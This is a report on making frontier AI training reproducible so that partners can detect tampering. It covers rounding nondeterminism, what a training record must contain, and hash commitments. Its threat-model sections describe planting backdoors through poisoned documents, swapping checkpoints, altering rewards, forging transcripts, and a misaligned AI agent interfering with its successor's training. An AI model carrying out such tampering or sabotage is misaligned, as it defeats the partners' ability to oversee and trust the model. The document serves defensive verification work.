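# Reproducible training and independent retraining as evidence against tampering in frontier AI models

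## What could retraining a model show about tampering?

Reproducible training means recording an AI model's training in enough detail that a second party can repeat it and get the same model. It is most useful as evidence against tampering when several states or organisations build a model together and each fears that another's people will secretly alter it. If a second party can repeat the training and compare the results, a secret change should show up as a mismatch. The training party runs the original training and keeps the record, and the replaying party repeats all or part of the training. Tampering is a secret change to the model's data, code, settings or weights that the project did not approve. The change people fear most is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger or situation.

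### How a training run works

Developers produce a modern AI model's behaviour through training rather than writing it by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such a model as a network of simple processing nodes, with a number called a weight for the strength of each connection. During training, an algorithm measures the network's mistakes on examples and adjusts the weights to reduce them. For a language model, the examples are text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the algorithm measures how badly the model predicts each next token.

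In each training step, the computers take one batch of data, calculate for every weight which direction of change would reduce the error on that batch, and then update all the weights together. The next step depends on more than the current weights. The optimizer, the rule that turns those calculations into updates, usually keeps running averages from earlier steps. A schedule sets how big the updates are at each point in the run, and random numbers determine such things as the order of the data. The weights, optimizer values, random-number state, schedule position and place in the data together make up the training state. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state from which the run can resume, and a segment is the series of steps between two consecutive checkpoints.

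*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese models, gives an idea of the scale of a frontier training run. The larger model has 1.6 trillion weights and trained on 33 trillion tokens, in batches that grew to 94.4 million tokens. At the largest batch size, that would take about 350,000 steps, and the actual run took more because the early batches were smaller. When the error suddenly jumped, the training system went back a short way and continued for a while under a modified procedure. Anyone repeating the run would also have to reproduce these rollbacks and temporary changes.

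All this is pretraining, which produces a base model that is good at continuing text but little else. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. DeepSeek's engineers fine-tuned specialist models on examples from particular domains, then trained them further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a reward signal scores the attempts. Finally, they distilled the specialists' abilities into one model. For tasks with no easily checked answer, the model itself scored the attempts, and the engineers also trained the model to do this scoring.

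### A model with several owners

No jointly built frontier model exists yet, but people have drawn up plans for one. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project with nine founding states, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany, which would hire one or more companies to develop the model. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and host half the data centres. Every founding member's leadership would have access to kill switches, and each member would hold an encrypted part of the weights, which nobody could decrypt unless two thirds of the founders agreed. These safeguards would help stop a member from taking the model for itself, but would do much less to stop one from secretly changing it during development.

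Suppose an engineer from one member state wants to do that. The engineer could slip documents into the training data, and it may not take many. *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank IAPS (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), cites an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. The engineer could also change the training code after the partners have reviewed it, or replace a genuine checkpoint with a doctored copy of the model trained elsewhere. In post-training, the engineer could alter the reward so that reinforcement learning favors behavior nobody agreed to.

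Banerjee and Aarne want particular scrutiny of executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access as a business need. They also count misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers, since companies already use models to help write code and a misaligned model could interfere with the training of its successor.

Tests of a finished model can miss hidden behaviour if it is narrow enough. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that small demonstrations of such behaviour already get past auditors who see only a model's outputs. Evidence about how a model was made is therefore useful in addition to these tests.

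### Three claims to keep apart

A partner who receives the final weights would like to believe three different things about them:

1. These weights result from the declared recipe, meaning the stated data, code and settings, run as stated.
2. The declared recipe and data were honest, with nothing planted in them beforehand.
3. The model behaves well.

Replay directly tests only whether the weights came from the declared recipe. If the engineer swaps a checkpoint, the recorded steps no longer lead to the recorded weights, and replaying the affected segment reveals the mismatch. If the engineer instead plants documents before the project finalizes its data set, the replaying party trains on the same documents and reproduces the same backdoor. Even without tampering, a model can make things up or pursue goals its builders never intended. A mismatch in replay doesn't prove tampering, because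 an engineer who fixed a bug and forgot to log it would also cause one.

Even people who know the difference between verifying how a model was trained and knowing what it learned can blur the two. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a small language model they trained at the company Gensyn so that outsiders could audit the run. They correctly write that the audit guarantees that the model "was trained exactly as declared" but doesn't remove its biases. They go too far when they add that an auditor can be absolutely certain which biases may be present. The auditor can be certain which data went in, but that doesn't establish what training on 400 billion tokens did to the model. Their statement about backdoors is more careful, since it covers only attacks that use undisclosed data.

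Still, showing that the declared computation took place indirectly helps the partners check the inputs for tampering. Once they know that the record is complete and true, they know it contains everything that shaped the weights. A tamperer then has to leave the poison in data or code that every partner can search, even years later with better tools.

### Exact replay, approximate replay and independent retraining

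An exact replay starts from a checkpoint, reruns the recorded steps on the same inputs and must end with identical bits. Donaghy and colleagues released their model of 1.6 billion weights with its full pretraining data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. It changes if even one bit of the data changes, so a publisher who has released a hash cannot swap the data later without someone noticing. An auditor chooses a step and reruns it on a single ordinary machine, which works one by one through the tasks that 48 data-centre processors had shared. The auditor then checks whether the result matches to the last bit.

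Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, where the same machine and software give the same bits every time, from bitwise reproducibility, where different machines, including those with different chip types, give the same bits. Standard training software often has a mode for determinism, but an auditor who retrains a model on different hardware needs bitwise reproducibility. The deterministic mode does not provide this, because chips differ in how they order and round their sums.

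Approximate replay re-runs the same training steps and accepts a result that is close enough to the original. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking whether researchers did the training they report, re-runs randomly chosen segments this way. On one test model, a convolutional network, the processors did not produce identical bits on each run, so the tolerance had to range from 0.05 to 0.84. The spot-checks had a false-alarm rate of 3%. A wider tolerance leaves more room for tampering that changes a segment only slightly. *Training Witnesses* (2026) reduces the amount of re-running by combining quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional replay challenges. Liu and Sharma tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights.

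In independent retraining, the second party trains the model again with at least some inputs of its own choosing, such as other data, other code or another random seed, and then compares the two models' behavior rather than their weights. Donaghy and colleagues did something close to this, although the same group did both runs. They kept the architecture, the recipe and the order of the data, and changed the software and the number format. After 400 billion tokens, the two models' average prediction errors differed by about 0.2 nats, which means that one model gave the correct next token roughly 20% more probability than the other. Nobody had tampered with either model, so a second party looking for a backdoor would have to distinguish its effects from honest differences of that size. But unlike a replay, retraining produces a model that does not inherit a fault in whichever input the second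 party replaced.

### Who has asked for such evidence

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for states that distrust each other to verify large training runs (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022). Shavit was concerned with arms control more than tampering, and imagined states that agree on rules for training powerful models and then need to check on each other, much as nuclear inspectors do. He treated the developer as a "covert adversary", willing to break the rules only if it can still appear to comply.

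In this scheme, a chip's firmware saves a hash, at random moments, of whatever part of the model's weights is in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a training transcript containing the settings, the data in order, and a series of checkpoints. An inspector later picks a chip, reads the hash and asks for the transcript that leads to those weights. The inspector must then check whether the transcript is genuine.

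Shavit gives four reasons why rerunning the whole training is unworkable as a test for tampering. The developer would not want to reveal its data, weights and settings. The rerun would take as much computing as the original. Hardware noise would make even two honest runs diverge. And the developer might construct a false transcript that ends at the model's exact weights.

Shavit therefore borrowed from Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 method for proving who trained a model. The verifier replays a sample of the training run by picking some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starting from the earlier one in each pair and running the recorded batches. A segment passes if the distance between the recomputed weights W′ and the later checkpoint's recorded weights W is below a small tolerance ε (‖W − W′‖ < ε). The tolerance depends on the hardware noise and the number of steps.

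A state hiding a forbidden run is a harder opponent than someone falsely claiming to own a model. It has the true transcript, and it may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original training cost. Shavit defined the requirements for a protocol that would work against such an opponent, called Proof-of-Training-Transcript. The protocol must accept honest transcripts with high probability, and forging a transcript that passes with substantially different data or settings must take more than a set amount of computing time. The paper leaves constructing such a protocol as an open problem. By then, researchers had fooled the original Proof-of-Learning check with forged records.

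In the paper's list of next steps, Shavit suggests that better detection of forged transcripts may help in "proving that no backdoors were inserted into ML models". Taken literally, this is too strong, because a genuine transcript rules out only backdoors that came from outside the training it records.

A joint project would be better placed than Shavit's rival states on most of the four obstacles, though the cost of the computing would remain. Partners who share a recipe have less to hide from one another, and they can agree beforehand on chips and software that reproduce results exactly. They can also require the training party to commit to each checkpoint during the run, before it knows which segments will be checked, which makes a forgery much harder to prepare. Shavit proposed a commitment to the data and settings at the start of training, but noted that it is not obvious how to do this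 for reinforcement learning, where the data are generated during the run.

Banerjee and Aarne call for repeatable training runs with tampering in mind. They write about AI integrity, which they define as ensuring that AI systems are free from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise their outputs or behaviour. The term comes from information security, where integrity is grouped with confidentiality (keeping secrets) and availability (keeping systems running). They think integrity gets the least attention of the three relative to its importance. They divide attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion ranges from a broad political slant, which is fairly easy to detect, through backdoors to what they call sophisticated secret loyalties, where a model schemes for the attacker across many situations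 without needing a trigger. They think current models aren't capable of such scheming but may soon be.

Banerjee and Aarne sort the defences into four groups: security of the infrastructure, audits of the data, audits of the model, and AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a model in use on the assumption that it may be compromised. Repeatable training belongs to infrastructure security. Once a model is in service, its weights should never change, so anyone can compare their hash with a reference. During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed reference. For this stage, Banerjee and Aarne see promise in "deterministic, replicable training runs that can be independently audited", citing Shavit, and explain in a footnote that auditors who cannot reproduce a run "may struggle to rule out foul play". They say the problem needs more research. Determinism alone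 would not be enough for their purpose, since a run that repeats only on the original machines would leave the auditor dependent on the training party's computers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also lists proof-of-training and proof-of-learning among its research priorities, but for a different purpose. The aim there is to establish what a stock of chips was used for, and so to rule out large unaudited systems.

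Developers have their own reasons to want part of this. DeepSeek's engineers built deterministic routines for their whole training pipeline, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports minimal loss of speed. They wanted the routines for tracking down hardware faults, software bugs and sudden jumps in the error, which does not require convincing a suspicious partner.

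## Why does the same training code give different models?

Two runs of the same training code on the same data usually produce slightly different models, even when nobody has tampered with either. Most of the difference comes from rounding. Chips round their results, so the total of a long sum depends on the order of addition, and fast training software often lets that order vary. Replaying a run exactly requires dealing with every place where the order can vary.

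### Rounding and the order of addition

A chip stores each number with a fixed number of digits, so it has to round the result of nearly every addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from the left, it gets 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00. Adding the other 0.004 gives 1.00 again after rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which the same rule rounds to 1.01.

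Real chips do the same in binary. They use floating-point numbers, which consist of some significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. In the common 32-bit format, adding 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸ and then subtracting 10⁸ gives 0, but subtracting 10⁸ from itself before adding 10⁻⁶ gives the correct answer, 10⁻⁶ (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, *DASH*, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers with a true total of zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, September 2025).

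A training step contains a very large number of such sums. In the forward pass, the model computes its predictions, mostly by multiplying matrices, and each number in the resulting matrix is a sum of products. In the backward pass, the software computes the gradient, which is a measure of how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of this work, have a hundred or more cores. They add a long list of numbers quickly by dividing it among the cores and then combining the subtotals.

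This needn't make the order unpredictable. Adding 1,024 numbers always takes 1,023 additions, but they don't have to happen one after another. Adding neighbours in pairs, then adding the pairs' totals in pairs, and so on, takes only 10 rounds. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that, in theory, software could always use this balanced order without losing any parallelism. In practice, software usually picks whichever order is fastest on the chip it is using.

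### Where the order changes

In an atomic addition, many cores add their subtotals to the same number in memory. The hardware ensures that every subtotal is included, but the cores add them in whatever order they finish, which depends on factors such as memory delays and the chip's temperature. The forward pass of a typical language model contains no atomic additions, according to Thinking Machines Lab. The backward pass often does, in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Qiang and colleagues ran the same attention backward pass ten times and found that the largest deviation in the gradient averaged between 0.00024 and 0.00049, depending on the type of attention. With a fixed order, the deviation was zero.

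The order of addition can also change in matrix multiplications. If a multiplication has too few outputs to keep all the cores busy, the software may split each output's sum into pieces and give them to different cores, which is called split-K. The result repeats exactly as long as the sums are split in the same places and the pieces are added in the same order. But the software chooses where to split according to the size of the matrices. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, doesn't report these choices, so Yang and colleagues used rounding to infer them. They put a large number, its negative and a tiny number at different positions in a sum whose other terms were zero. If the tiny number was added to the large one before the negative cancelled it, the tiny number was lost to rounding. In one case, this showed that the library was splitting sums of 576 products into three parts of 192.

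The result also depends on the choice of kernel, the small program that carries out an operation on the GPU. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library chooses its kernels by undisclosed rules. Other software uses an autotuner, which times many versions of a kernel on the machine and keeps the fastest. Timings vary, so two runs of the same code can settle on versions that add numbers in different orders. Updating the chip's driver can also change the arithmetic. Yang and colleagues built a checker that groups compiled kernels with identical results, so that an autotuner can pick the fastest kernel in a group without changing the result. They also rebuilt cuBLAS's matrix multiplication in readable code that matches it bit for bit on three NVIDIA chips, except where a bug makes cuBLAS drop the end of some very long sums. Someone replaying a training run could therefore inspect arithmetic that they would otherwise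 have to trust NVIDIA for.

During training, GPUs usually work on different parts of a batch and then add up their gradients over the network. The usual methods pass partial sums around a ring or up a tree of machines, so the order of addition depends on how the machines are connected. DeepSeek's engineers replaced this with a direct exchange, in which each GPU collects the other GPUs' gradients for its share of the weights and adds them locally in 32-bit precision. *DeepSeek-V4* cites the accumulation of rounding errors as the reason, but a local sum is also easier to keep in a fixed order.

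Changing the number of GPUs can change how many subtotals a sum is split into. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows this for tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs share the matrices of one layer, and offers kernels that give the same result for any number of GPUs. By contrast, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports tests in which spreading a model's layers over one, two or four GPUs left its outputs identical, because the GPUs passed only finished results to one another. But if a training run loses some machines and continues on fewer, its arithmetic may change partway through.

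Random-number generators are another source of differences. Random numbers set the initial weights, shuffle the data and determine which parts of the network to switch off for a step (dropout). DeepSeek's engineers also round some gradients up or down at random before sending them between machines. A seed, the generator's starting value, fixes the sequence of numbers, but Hatta (2026) notes in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that the numbers a run draws can also depend on how the system schedules its workers. If two processes share a generator and swap order between runs, each gets the number the other got before. Data loaders have a similar problem because several processes usually prepare documents in parallel. If a batch takes whichever documents are ready first, its contents can depend on disk speed.

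Developers can largely fix the seeds and the data order with careful programming. The experiments in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), on small language models, used one random number generator per run and drew its numbers in a documented order. Repeated runs of the same configuration still differed by up to about 0.02 nats in prediction error, or roughly 2% in the probability of the correct next token, because the order of addition on the GPU varied between runs.

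In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can immediately become a large one. The model has many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that scores them and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model uses only about 3% of its weights for any one token. If two experts have nearly the same score, a change in the last digit can reverse their ranking and send the token through different weights. *DeepSeek-V4* avoids this in the first few layers with experts by choosing the experts with a fixed hash of the token's identity, which rounding cannot affect.

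Cankaya separates operations that run in a truly random order, such as atomic additions, from those whose order is determined by the circumstances. The distinction matters for replay because a training party can record the circumstances. Cankaya ran several language models without any special settings and got bit-identical results whenever the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and degree of tensor parallelism were the same, even on different A100 chips rented from two cloud providers. The only exception was a compressed-model kernel that used atomic additions. These tests covered inference (running a finished model). Training adds the backward pass, where atomic additions are more common.

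### How a last-digit difference grows

A difference in one training step carries over into the next. A simple training step replaces a weight w with w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η sets the step size. If two runs differ by a small amount δ in this weight, their gradients differ by about hδ, where h is the curvature, or how fast the gradient changes with the weight. After the step, the difference is about (1 − ηh)δ. It shrinks if the curvature is positive but not too large, and grows if the curvature is negative or very large. Growth of just 0.1% per step would multiply the difference by about 22,000 over 10,000 steps, and every step can add new rounding differences.

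In practice, very small changes are enough to produce a different model. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) changed a single weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that the 32-bit format allows. The trained models then varied about as much as models trained with different random seeds or other common sources of randomness.

The timing of the change also matters. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a small image classifier up to a chosen point, copied it, slightly altered one copy and trained both with the same data order and deterministic arithmetic. They then measured how far the error rose along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. A large rise means that the two runs have found separate solutions. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to cause a large rise. The same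 changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only changes about 10% as large as the initial weights still had any such effect.

*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also reports that a change of size 10⁻⁷ early in training can lead to a clearly different network. But Kwok and colleagues found that differences did not grow exponentially over training, so the simple calculation above explains why they grow but predicts their speed poorly. Later stages of training are not always less sensitive to small changes. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language models BERT and OLMo, longer pretraining sometimes made the outcome more sensitive. Their pretraining experiments used small networks, so it is unclear how well the figures apply to a frontier run.

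A party that replays training from the beginning can't expect to reach the original weights if even one early sum comes out differently. Starting from a checkpoint gives a difference fewer steps to grow. This helps if the parties accept a close match, but not if they compare hashes.

### Determinism, bitwise reproducibility and batch invariance

NVIDIA's software for adding long lists of numbers shows the difference between determinism and bitwise reproducibility. *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* describes three settings. The loosest allows atomic additions, so the total can change from run to run. The default is deterministic, since it adds in a fixed tree and always gives the same total on the same GPU. The strictest is bitwise reproducible across NVIDIA GPUs, so different GPUs give the same total. It sorts the numbers into a fixed set of size ranges before adding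 them, and takes 20% to 30% longer on large lists. These settings cover only this one kind of operation, so even the strictest does not make a whole training run reproducible.

Batch invariance is a separate property from determinism. An operation is batch-invariant if its result for one example stays the same, bit for bit, however many other examples the chip processes alongside it. A program can be deterministic without being batch-invariant, since it may always give the same results for the same batch but slightly different results for the same example in a larger batch.

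Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed that this is the main reason why chatbots can give different answers to the same question even when they always choose the most likely next token. The server groups together requests that arrive at about the same time, and the size of the group affects how the kernels add numbers. The company asked Qwen3-235B 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 distinct answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

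The company measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports slowdowns of mostly 25% to 45% for another inference program, with an average of about 34% for two of its attention kernels.

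In pretraining, the batch size follows a schedule, so an exact rerun on the same set-up can use the same batches and doesn't need batch invariance. Batch invariance becomes useful when whoever repeats the run has fewer machines and wants to process a batch in smaller portions. It isn't enough on its own, because the gradient for each weight is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, and the order of that sum also has to stay fixed. Batch invariance matters more in reinforcement learning, where one program generates the text and another trains on it.

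### What determinism costs on the same hardware

Most operations in training can be made deterministic with little slowdown. Qiang and colleagues explain that large training batches give a GPU enough separate sums to work on that it rarely needs to split one between cores. The backward pass of attention slows down more. In FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, each core handles one block of text, and many cores contribute to the same gradients. The deterministic mode makes them add their contributions in a fixed order, so some have to wait. This reduces the speed of the attention backward pass by up to 37.9%. A whole training step should slow down much less, since attention is only part of the work.

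In a language model, the waiting is worse because each token can use only the tokens before it. A core with an early block of text has to process almost all the later tokens, while a core with the last block has little to do. One schedule in *DASH* gives each core a long job and a short one, and staggers their starting points so that no two cores add to the same gradient at once. A simpler schedule makes the cores go through the tokens in reverse, so that short jobs finish early and free their cores for other work. In the paper's simplified model, the best schedule takes about half as long as the original.

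Real chips gain less, because the more complex schedule can need more of a core's fastest memory than is available, and signals between cores take time. On NVIDIA's H800 chips, the new schedules made the attention backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as the old deterministic version. If the largest loss and the largest gain occurred in the same case, the deterministic version would still be about 20% slower than the unordered one. For a complete model block, including the forward pass and other operations, the average gain was around 5%.

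DeepSeek's engineers went further and made their deterministic kernels batch-invariant, for both training and inference. For matrix multiplication, they replaced cuBLAS with their own library and mostly gave up split-K. In one place where they still needed it, each core writes its piece of the sum separately, and a second kernel adds the pieces in a fixed order. In the attention backward pass, each core likewise stores its subtotals in its own space in memory instead of using atomic additions. For the experts, where several GPUs send results to the same place, the engineers work out the token order beforehand and give each GPU a separate space.

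The simplest way to make attention batch-invariant during text generation is to have one core process each sequence from start to finish, but most of the chip then sits idle during the last few sequences. The engineers therefore wrote a second kernel for those sequences, which splits each one across several cores but adds in exactly the same order as the first kernel. They also turned off compiler shortcuts that make calculations faster but less accurate.

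*DeepSeek-V4* does not quantify the small loss of speed, but measurements by Yang and colleagues make a small loss plausible. They changed a widely used GPU compiler so that it always adds in the balanced order, and 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10% of the speed they had without a fixed order. A few became faster because fixing the order let the compiler rearrange the data more freely.

Developers who want determinism for debugging need to switch it on before a problem appears. If the error suddenly jumps during training, they can be sure of reproducing the jump and taking more measurements only if the original run was deterministic. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, write that deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry. A joint project that wants it for debugging shouldn't count the expense as a cost of verification. Agreement between different types of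 chips is much more expensive and harder to justify for debugging alone. The run by Donaghy and colleagues, which achieved this agreement, used only about 5% of its chips' peak computing speed, roughly a tenth of what well-optimised ordinary software achieves.

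## What must be recorded to make a run replayable?

To replay a training run exactly, the second party needs everything that affected the result. Writing one training step as a function makes it easier to work out what that includes:

Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, xₜ)

Here Sₜ is the training state before step t, xₜ is the batch of data, and F is the calculation that turns them into the next state. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses almost the same formula to define what an auditor needs when a company pays someone else to fine-tune a model. A record must contain the state at the start of each segment, every batch, and enough detail about F to rerun it with the same rounding.

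### The state, the batches and the calculation

A model's weights are enough to use it, but not to continue training it. The widely used Adam optimizer also keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. With typical settings, a new gradient g changes them to 0.9m + 0.1g and 0.95v + 0.05g². The weight then moves by ηm/√v, where η sets the step size.

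Suppose a weight's gradient has been steady at some positive value g for a long time. Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square are then m = g and v = g², so the weight moves by the learning rate η in each step. Someone who has only the weights must start both averages at zero. After the next batch, m = 0.1g and v = 0.05g², and the weight moves by only 0.45η. Adam corrects for averages that started at zero, but the correction depends on the number of steps taken, so that count must also be recorded. Restoring the averages but resetting the count makes the weight move by 2.2η in the next step.

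| Item in the record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The replay can only start from the beginning of the run |
| Optimizer averages and step count | Updates have the wrong size and direction |
| Random-number state | Dropout switches off different parts of the network |
| Schedule position | The step size comes from the wrong point in the run |
| Place in the data | The replay repeats or misses documents |
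| Exact batches, in order | The same documents, grouped differently, give different gradients |
| Training code and settings | The replay carries out a different calculation |
| Library, compiler and driver versions | A different kernel may add numbers in a different order |
| Chip type | The chip may round differently, or the software may choose another kernel |
| Cluster layout | The software splits sums among the GPUs in different places |
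| Numerical settings | Number formats and compiler shortcuts change the rounding |

The last four items usually change only the last digits, but that is enough to make every later hash differ. Hatta notes that PyTorch, a common training framework, doesn't generally guarantee identical results across versions. The record should therefore include the software itself, since a version number is little help if nobody can still install that version.

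Training software can also depend on something its developers forgot to list. Liu and Sharma reduce this risk by saving the compiled program for a training step. Modern frameworks compile a step into a program that keeps nothing from earlier steps, so anything it depends on must be an input.

*Checkpointing and Deterministic Training for Deep Learning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presented DETrain, which automatically finds the parts of the training state that a checkpoint is missing. It traces a training program and looks for values that the program computes before a checkpoint and uses afterwards. It saves the small values and regenerates the large ones. For example, it recovers the order of a shuffled data set by repeating all the earlier shuffles without the training. DETrain also gives each training example its own random-number generator, so that the numbers no longer depend on the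 order in which parts of the program draw them.

Xu and colleagues tested DETrain on 29 models. They trained each one twice from the beginning and resumed it from four checkpoints, and all six runs of each model ended with identical weights. Training took about 15% longer on average in PyTorch and 46% longer in TensorFlow. For the PyTorch models, the extra state added about 10 kilobytes to each checkpoint. But these were small models training on a single GPU, so cluster layout didn't matter. Hatta describes another record-and-replay system from the same year that exactly reproduced seven models, one of them commercial.

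### What happens during a long run

In a short experiment, F usually stays the same throughout. Frontier runs stop and restart all the time, often with something changed. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure from Meta of about one hardware failure every 2.8 hours on 16,000 GPUs. At that rate, a 54-day run like the one that produced Llama 3 would have about 470 failures. One ByteDance job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days.

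A restart doesn't prevent a run from being replayed if the checkpoint contains the whole training state. After changing the code to make it faster, ByteDance's engineers sometimes restart from several steps back and check that the loss matches the original curve bit for bit.

Faulty chips are a bigger problem. Some GPUs occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error, and a single wrong gradient then affects the whole model through the shared update. In one case, Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines. If nobody notices the fault, a replay on healthy chips will not match the original run, even if the record is complete and everyone was honest.

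Staff also change runs on purpose. Over three months, Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts for changes to code or data, across about 778,000 language-model training jobs. Engineers adjust settings, skip batches that seem to cause trouble, increase the share of mathematics and code later in training, and add machines when they move to longer texts. ByteDance's system can also delay a code change until the next failure, so a restart that appears to be only a response to a hardware problem may also introduce new code. To replay such a run, a second party has to know the exact step at which each change took effect.

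Many interventions follow a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's error. *COPUS* (2026) describes two older cases. Google's PaLM had roughly 20 spikes, which its engineers handled by going back about 100 steps and skipping the batch that seemed responsible. The staff training Meta's OPT lowered the step size before restarting.

Rules that skip batches automatically can depend on earlier training steps. One rule in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) skips a batch and undoes the change to the optimizer if the batch's error is more than seven standard deviations from the average over the last 1,000 steps. A replay that starts from a checkpoint without those 1,000 error values could skip different batches. A log of the skipped batches is enough for the replay, but the partners also need the rule and its inputs to check whether each skip was legitimate, because choosing which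 batches to skip is a way of choosing the training data.

Some changes to the model are not training steps. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a largest model with 375 billion weights. Its developers kept the step size constant throughout pretraining and averaged the last few checkpoints instead of lowering the step size at the end. Replaying the recorded batches would not reproduce that average, so the record needs a separate entry with the checkpoints and the averaging formula.

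After a rollback, the discarded steps no longer contribute to the final weights. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an earlier model from the same group, reconstructs the "clean run" by joining the checkpoints that led to the final model. The clean run is enough to replay the model, but a project worried about tampering should also record the abandoned branches. An engineer who can restart from the same checkpoint ten times and keep the version they like best has some influence over the model, even if no one tampered with any surviving step.

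A run across several data centres needs a more detailed record. If the sites combine their gradients at every step, the record must include the order in which the gradients are combined. If the sites train separately for a while before averaging their weights, each site's training state must be saved. If a site drops out, the record must include the step at which the others took over its share of the data.

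Failing to log one of these changes can make an honest run impossible to replay. If an engineer halves the step size at step 200,000 to calm a spike and does not record it, the replay will fail in that segment and every later one until someone works out what happened. To avoid relying on the engineer's word, a joint project could have the training software refuse any change that is not already in the log. Each entry would contain the step, the old and new values, the reason, and the names of the people who requested and approved the change.

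### Fixing the record with hashes

A complete record is poor evidence if the training party can rewrite it later. Giving the partners hashes of the record prevents this, and a hash is typically only 32 bytes long, even for terabytes of data.

Suppose a run produces four checkpoints, C₁ to C₄, with hashes h₁ to h₄. In a hash chain, each link is a hash of the previous link together with the next checkpoint's hash:

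L₁ = H(h₁), L₂ = H(L₁, h₂), L₃ = H(L₂, h₃), L₄ = H(L₃, h₄)

If someone alters C₂, h₂ changes, and so do L₂, L₃ and L₄. Swapping two checkpoints also changes the links, so the last link determines the whole history and its order. A chain is convenient during training because the training party can add a link whenever it saves a checkpoint.

A Merkle tree combines the same hashes in pairs:

a = H(h₁, h₂), b = H(h₃, h₄), R = H(a, b)

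The partners need to keep only the root, R. To prove that C₃ belongs to the record, the training party gives them C₃, h₄ and a. They hash C₃ to get h₃, combine it with h₄ to get b, and check that a and b give R. They don't need to see the other three checkpoints. With 1,024 checkpoints, a proof needs ten extra hashes, because each level of the tree halves the number of branches. If the partners had kept only the last link of a chain instead, they might need about a thousand.

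A project can use both, as Xia and colleagues do. In *SciCheck*, the person training the model builds a tree for each pass through the data and puts its root on a public ledger. Many frontier runs pass through most of their data only once, so a joint project would probably build a tree at fixed intervals, such as once a day.

The record also needs hashes of the batches. A plain hash can reveal which public documents are in a batch, because anyone who guesses them can hash the guess and check for a match. To prevent this, Xia and colleagues add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it and reveal that number only to the auditor.

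The hashes protect the record only if the training party sends them to the other parties during the run, since someone who can alter C₂ can also recalculate every hash that follows. Suppose an engineer decides, after training has finished, that C₃ should contain a backdoor. If the partners have no hashes yet, the engineer can add poisoned documents to the batches before C₃, repeat the training from C₂ onward and hash everything again. The new record is consistent, and every segment replays correctly. The poison is still in the recorded data, but nobody can tell that it was added late, and the engineer has had months to find documents that look innocent.

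If the partners receive the hashes of each segment's batches before the segment starts and the checkpoint's hash when it ends, the engineer can no longer do this, because any change to the data has to be made before the engineer knows how training on that segment will go. If staff change the data mixture late in the run, the new mixture needs its own commitment before they use it.

Liu and Sharma's system sends its record to the verifier while training continues. Each step gets an entry with fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer values and the batch. The system signs each entry with a key that it uses only once, so someone who steals the current key can't re-sign earlier entries. With a model of 2 billion weights on two GPUs, the record-keeping and occasional replay checks made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. The system also counts an abandoned run as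 a failure, so that a trainer can't keep trying until the random checks miss the cheating. A frontier project could hardly apply that rule unchanged, because it sometimes has to roll back.

### Who writes the record

A hash shows that an entry has not changed since the partners received the hash, but not that the entry was true. Xia and colleagues raise this problem for fine-tuning, where a hired company could invent the error values it reports.

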